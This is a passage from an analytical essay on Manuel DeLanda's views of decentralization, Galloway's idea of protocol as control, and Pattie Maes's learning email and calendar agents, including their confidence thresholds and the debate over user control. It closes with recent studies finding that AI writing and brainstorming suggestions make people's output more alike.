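Decentralized routing also requires all the nodes to follow the same rules. In the ring of five, A found a new route to C only because E counted distance in the same way. Routes to B itself are harder to correct. After B fails, E's table still lists B as two links away, through A, so A enters B as three links away, through E. The figure keeps rising in later exchanges because the nodes rely on each other's outdated tables. The usual solution is a shared limit, such as sixteen links, at which every node treats the destination as unreachable. Although no node commands the others, a node with a different limit would disrupt its neighbours' routing.

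The media theorist Alexander Galloway turns this into a general argument in *Protocol* (2004), which builds on Deleuze's idea of a society of control, governed by continuous monitoring and adjustment. Galloway argues that control persists in decentralized networks through protocols, the technical standards that every participant has to follow. In his view, an open network has to exclude diversity at this level, because it can admit any computer only if all of them use the same protocols.

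Galloway also points out that the Internet combines two opposite kinds of protocol. The protocols that carry data let computers connect without a central authority, but the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, is a tree. To find a site whose name ends in ".fr", a computer with no stored answer asks a root server where the ".fr" servers are, then asks one of them about the site. Whoever controls the root could therefore make every ".fr" name unusable once the stored answers expired, though the machines behind the names would still run. This is a second exception to DeLanda's account, and unlike the operating systems, it affects the whole network.

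DeLanda thinks some standards increase variety, and he lectured on the subject in 1999 in "Does Convergence Imply Homogenization?". The Internet is good evidence for his view. Its basic protocol specifies how to address and label a packet but not what the packet contains, so Tim Berners-Lee could add the World Wide Web to the existing network without asking anyone to redesign it.

Interchangeable parts restricted the people who made them but gave more freedom to those who used them. In the arsenals, they deprived workers of their skill. In *1000 Years of War*, one of DeLanda's interviewers recalls that American soldiers in the Second World War could repair vehicles on the spot with parts from damaged ones, because many of the parts were interchangeable.

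The two positions are therefore closer than they look. Galloway is right that a standard constrains everyone who joins, and DeLanda that it can multiply what they do afterwards. They differ more over whether to call the constraint control. Following a protocol is different from obeying a general, but someone may have ordered everyone to adopt it. The Defense Department required every computer on the Arpanet to switch to the Internet's present protocols by January 1, 1983, and the operators had briefly blocked the old protocol the year before to show they were serious. Galloway has the better case here, because the meshwork adopted its common protocols under orders.

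### What changed after 1991

In the interface essay DeLanda keeps the main worry of the 1991 book, that machines will push people out of decisions, and he still thinks that interface design can prevent it. He also still prefers decentralization, and in the 2003 interview he openly calls it more desirable than centralization. He compares centralization to phosphorus, which feeds soil in small amounts but poisons it in excess, and the amount a particular soil can take has to be found by experiment.

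The military is much less prominent in the essay than in DeLanda's 1991 book. The machines that may take over decisions are now software agents working for ordinary users, rather than weapons and battle-management systems. DeLanda is also less confident in decentralization. In 1991 he mainly feared a centralizing army and hoped that experimenters outside it would use decentralized technology as a defence. The essay's warning about drift implies that taking decisions away from the generals is not enough.

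## Software agents that learn from their users

DeLanda's third case is the office computer. In the early 1990s, people mostly used it through the desktop metaphor, pointing at pictures of files and dragging them into folders. Several companies and laboratories wanted to hand part of that work to software agents. DeLanda thinks the kind of agent they build matters a great deal, because he expects one kind to make people's ways of working more alike and another, which learns from its user, to preserve their differences.

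Rieder's *Agent Technology and the Delegation-Paradigm in a Networked Society* traces programs that work unasked in the background to a 1963 program that automatically backed up files on an IBM computer. The newer agents had more personal jobs. Wobbrock's *The Law and Policy of Autonomous Software Agents* (1998) describes one from the company General Magic that bought theatre tickets, made dinner reservations and ordered flowers.

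In *Learning Interface Agents* (1993), Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok of the MIT Media Laboratory give the main argument for such help. The desktop style of working required users to start every task and monitor every event themselves, and more and more users had no training. Maes and Kozierok wanted a program that would behave like a new secretary, who is of little use in the first week but gradually learns the boss's habits.

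### The ideal user and the actual user

DeLanda contrasts two ways of giving an agent the knowledge it needs about its user. In symbolic AI, designers program a machine with explicit rules and a model of its world in advance. For an office agent, that world includes the user, so the designers have to decide what an ideal user would want. Maes and Kozierok cite UCEgo, a program that helped people use the Unix operating system and relied on extensive knowledge of Unix and of users' goals. They object that somebody has to enter this knowledge by hand, and that it stays the same even if it is wrong or the user's habits change.

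In Behavioral AI, competent behaviour arises from simple modules interacting with the environment or the user. DeLanda had already described this approach in his 1995 essay on homes, where he credits Maes with the clearest account of it. His example there is a robot with a module that only avoids collisions. In a walled room, the robot ends up following the walls, although it has no map. The approach's slogan was that the world is its own best model, and the equivalent in an office would be that the user is the best model of the user.

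Maes's office agents fit the description only loosely. Each has a memory of examples and a procedure for comparing them, rather than many small modules whose interactions produce a skill. But as with the wall-following robot, nobody specified in advance what their environment, in this case the user, would be like.

### How the mail agent decides

Whenever the user acts on a message, the agent stores the situation and the action as a pair. The situation includes the sender, the recipients, the keywords in the subject line and whether the user has replied. When a new message arrives, the agent computes the message's distance from every stored situation by multiplying the difference in each feature by a weight and adding up the results.

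Both the differences and the weights come from the user's own record. Two senders are close together if the user has usually treated their messages the same way. The sender gets a large weight if it has been a good predictor of what the user did with a message.

The agent then looks only at the N closest situations. Each action gets a score, which is the sum of 1/distance over the situations in which the user took that action, and the agent predicts the action with the highest score. It also computes its confidence:

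confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂) / N

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest situation with the predicted action, and d₂ is the distance to the nearest one with a different action. n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of situations of each kind among the N within a maximum distance, and n₂ is always at least one. A negative result counts as zero. Confidence is high when the user took the predicted action in many similar situations and a different action only in dissimilar ones.

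As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that N is 5, the maximum distance is 12 and a message arrives from a mailing list about a building project. These are the five closest messages in the memory:

| Stored message | Distance | What the user did | 1/distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Filed it in "Project" | 0.50 |
| B | 3 | Filed it in "Project" | 0.33 |
| C | 4 | Filed it in "Project" | 0.25 |
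| D | 6 | Filed it in "Later" | 0.17 |
| E | 15 | Deleted it | 0.07 |

"Project" wins with a score of 1.08. Message E is too far away to count toward the confidence, which comes to (1 − (2/3)/(6/1)) × 4/5, or about 0.71.

The agent compares its confidence in an action with two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold it suggests the action, and above the higher "do-it" threshold it acts without asking. The user sets both thresholds separately for each action and can require more confidence for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting. If the thresholds for filing are 0.3 and 0.8 and the agent's confidence falls between them, it suggests "Project" and waits.

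The user accepts, and the agent stores the new example. Suppose the next message from the list is at distance 1 from this one and as far from A, B, C and D as this one was. Four of the five closest examples now point to "Project", and the confidence rises to (1 − (1/4)/(6/1)) × 5/5, or about 0.96. After just one accepted suggestion, the agent files this message without asking.

Users can also teach the agent directly, for instance by making up a message with only the sender filled in and dragging it to a folder. The agent can explain a suggestion by showing the earlier cases it relied on. When its memory is full, it deletes its oldest examples, which also helps it keep up with users' changing habits.

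### Imaginary colleagues and real email

The first results came from a calendar agent that predicted how its user would respond to invitations. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, tested seven such agents on several months of simulated meetings in an imaginary research group. They left each agent's first five predictions out of the graphs because these were essentially random. After that, the agents made wrong predictions much less often, and their confidence rose for correct predictions and stayed low for wrong ones.

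This shows that the method can find a pattern when there is one. It is weaker evidence of how the agents would perform in offices, because the researchers had chosen the invented users' responses to fit the characteristics they had assigned. Maes and Kozierok expected real people to slow the agents down because they are less consistent.

A new agent also has a slow start. Lashkari, Metral and Maes (1994), in *Collaborative Interface Agents*, call this a major problem with learning agents, along with their inability to predict actions they have never seen their users take. The paper's solution is to have an agent with too little experience send a description of the new situation to other users' agents, each of which can reply with a prediction and a confidence level.

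The agent also keeps a trust value between 0 and 1 for each of the other agents, with separate values for different kinds of message. Trust rises when the other agent's prediction matches what the user then does and falls when it doesn't, and it changes more if that agent was very confident. To choose between replies, the agent multiplies each reply's confidence by the trust value and adds up the results for each action. Suppose one agent with a trust value of 0.9 recommends filing with confidence 0.5, and another with a trust value of 0.3 recommends deleting with confidence 0.9. The agent chooses filing, which scores 0.45, over deleting, which scores 0.27.

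The test in *Collaborative Interface Agents* used the real email of two graduate students, about 100 messages each over three days. On its own, one student's new agent needed about 40 examples before it could make suggestions consistently, even with a tell-me threshold of only 0.1. With help from the other student's agent, it made accurate and confident predictions from the start. But the two students were an easy case, because they belonged to the same research group and both filed messages from the same music mailing list for later reading. Testing one such pair doesn't show how well the method works among people with little in common.

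### Who should be in control?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, opposed replacing direct manipulation with agents. He debated Maes in March 1997 in the session *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), with Jim Miller of Apple as referee. According to the conference's press release (CHI 97, 1997), the case against agents is that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment, and direct manipulation gives them both. Shneiderman wanted users to see the objects they work on, act on them in small, reversible steps, and see the effect at once. They can then predict what the computer will do and take responsibility for the result.

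In the 1993 paper, Maes and Kozierok accept Shneiderman's argument that users would feel they had lost control if an agent were sophisticated and autonomous from the start. They answer that a learning agent becomes capable slowly, so users have time to understand how it makes decisions before delegating anything important. Maes also presented agents as an addition to direct manipulation, so users could still do the job by hand.

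This is a good answer for email, where users can usually move a misfiled message back. It is weaker once the agent's confidence crosses the do-it threshold, because users then see what the agent has done only if they ask for a report, and those who never ask may not learn that an important message went into the wrong folder. The thresholds let users decide how confident the agent must be, which gives them less control than Shneiderman wanted but much more than the ideal-user approach does. They also come close to the people-computer partnership that DeLanda called for in 1991.

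### Do learning agents preserve differences?

DeLanda's main argument for learning agents is that they preserve differences among the people who use them. A symbolic agent may be decentralized internally, since its designers can write it as a production system with no master program. But if a company puts the same agent on every desk, every employee has to work with the same picture of the ideal user, and the workplace becomes more uniform. A learning agent has no such picture and learns from how its own user behaves, so after a few months two colleagues who work differently will have agents that behave differently.

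Simon's question about who decides would show only that the symbolic agent is decentralized. DeLanda's wider definition of the two structures also depends on whether the elements become more alike. Counting the users among those elements shows that the agent may make them more alike, a possible drawback that isn't visible in the program's internal structure. DeLanda doesn't treat variety as good in itself, since he warns against glorifying meshworks.

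The inference is plausible but weaker than it looks, because a learning agent can preserve differences between people only if they already exist. Maes and Kozierok say that their method makes sense only if users' behaviour is repetitive and differs a lot from person to person, and that the knowledge-based approach may work better if everybody has the same habits. Similar habits may be common. In their own test, they based most of the imaginary users on real people, but had to make a few up because several of the real ones had very similar preferences.

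Designers also still decide what information the agent can use. The calendar agent's programmers chose the 32 features it used to describe every situation. If someone turns down meetings because of a sick parent, and no feature records anything related to that, the agent will treat the refusals as noise.

Because the agents collaborate, the new student's agent started out with another person's habits, and a busy user might accept its suggestions instead of forming habits of their own. The trust values partly counter this, since an agent comes to rely on agents whose users behave like its own user. But that could also produce clusters of similar users who mostly reinforce each other, which would be closer to the localization DeLanda warned about than to a meshwork.

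### Control by adjustment

Rhizome's *Intelligent Agents in the Societies of Control*, the unsigned post that found DeLanda too enthusiastic about agents, criticises him using the work of his favourite philosopher, Gilles Deleuze. In "Postscript on the Societies of Control" (1990), Deleuze argued that older institutions such as the school, the barracks and the factory enclosed people and moulded them into a standard shape. In the newer society of control, people move around more freely, but what each of them may do keeps changing. Deleuze borrows Guattari's example of a city where residents open doors with an electronic card that may be refused on a given day or at certain hours. He considers the computer that tracks everyone's position more important than the barrier.

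If Deleuze is right, an agent that adapts to each user may not free users from control. DeLanda praises such an agent for constantly "looking over the users shoulder", a phrase Maes and Kozierok also use, and the post replies that this is how the new kind of control works. Everything users do supplies more data about them.

The post also makes a second objection. It cites the art collective Critical Art Ensemble's claim that people who believe someone is observing them are less likely to behave unusually, and mentions companies that count their employees' keystrokes. If so, the agent would make people more alike. This conflicts with the first objection, which accepts that agents would produce the variety DeLanda expects but denies that it frees anyone. Both objections can be true in different workplaces, but the second needs evidence about how people behave around such agents, and the post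 gives none.

DeLanda could answer that monitoring is harmful only if somebody else uses the results. A secretary also knows a great deal about the boss. In Maes's prototypes the user sets the thresholds, can inspect the agent's actions and can ignore its advice, so the agent adjusts to the user. This reply seems fair for an agent that belongs to its user and keeps its memory on the user's computer.

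The essay leaves open what happens if the employer owns the agent. The list of situations and actions that helps an employee file messages would then also show the employer whom the employee answers first and which invitations they avoid. The calendar agent also kept ratings of how important its user considered each colleague. To schedule a group meeting, the organizer's agent requested these ratings from all the other agents, so the organizer's computer could in principle end up holding everyone's ratings of everyone else. Wobbrock was already worried in 1998 that collaborating agents might unlawfully disclose information to each other.

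The agents also gave more weight to the preferences of people whom the others rated highly, so a professor's free afternoon could easily count for more than a student's. The negotiation could reproduce the office hierarchy quite closely, even though no central program ran it.

### One model for everybody

Recent experiments partly test DeLanda's prediction, though with assistants very different from Maes's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food, with or without AI suggestions for completing their sentences. The suggestions pushed the Indian participants toward Western writing styles. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, found a similar effect on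 ideas. When participants were asked to invent a toy that used a brick and a fan, nine people with ChatGPT's help independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

Varying the assistant seems to help keep stories diverse. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation*, gave writers plot ideas from ten AI "personas" with different backgrounds and tastes, and the resulting stories were as varied as those people wrote without AI. This is encouraging for DeLanda, but the researchers designed the personas rather than deriving them from the writers' habits. The study therefore shows that different suggestions lead to different stories, and leaves open whether an assistant that learns from its user would have the same effect.

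Learning from examples is evidently not enough to preserve differences between users if everybody gets the same learner. A modern assistant learned from examples, as Maes's agents did, rather than from a handwritten model of an ideal user, so by DeLanda's labels it should be on the side of variety. But Maes's agents each learned from one person, or at most borrowed from a few others, whereas millions of people share a single language model that a company trained on text from a vast number of writers. Personalization usually means adding notes about the user to the model's input, while the trained model stays the same for everyone.

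The two kinds of assistant also behave differently when they have little information about what a user wants. Maes's agent finds no similar examples, so its confidence stays below the tell-me threshold and the user has to decide alone. A language model usually answers anyway, and its answer is likely to resemble the one it gives everybody else.
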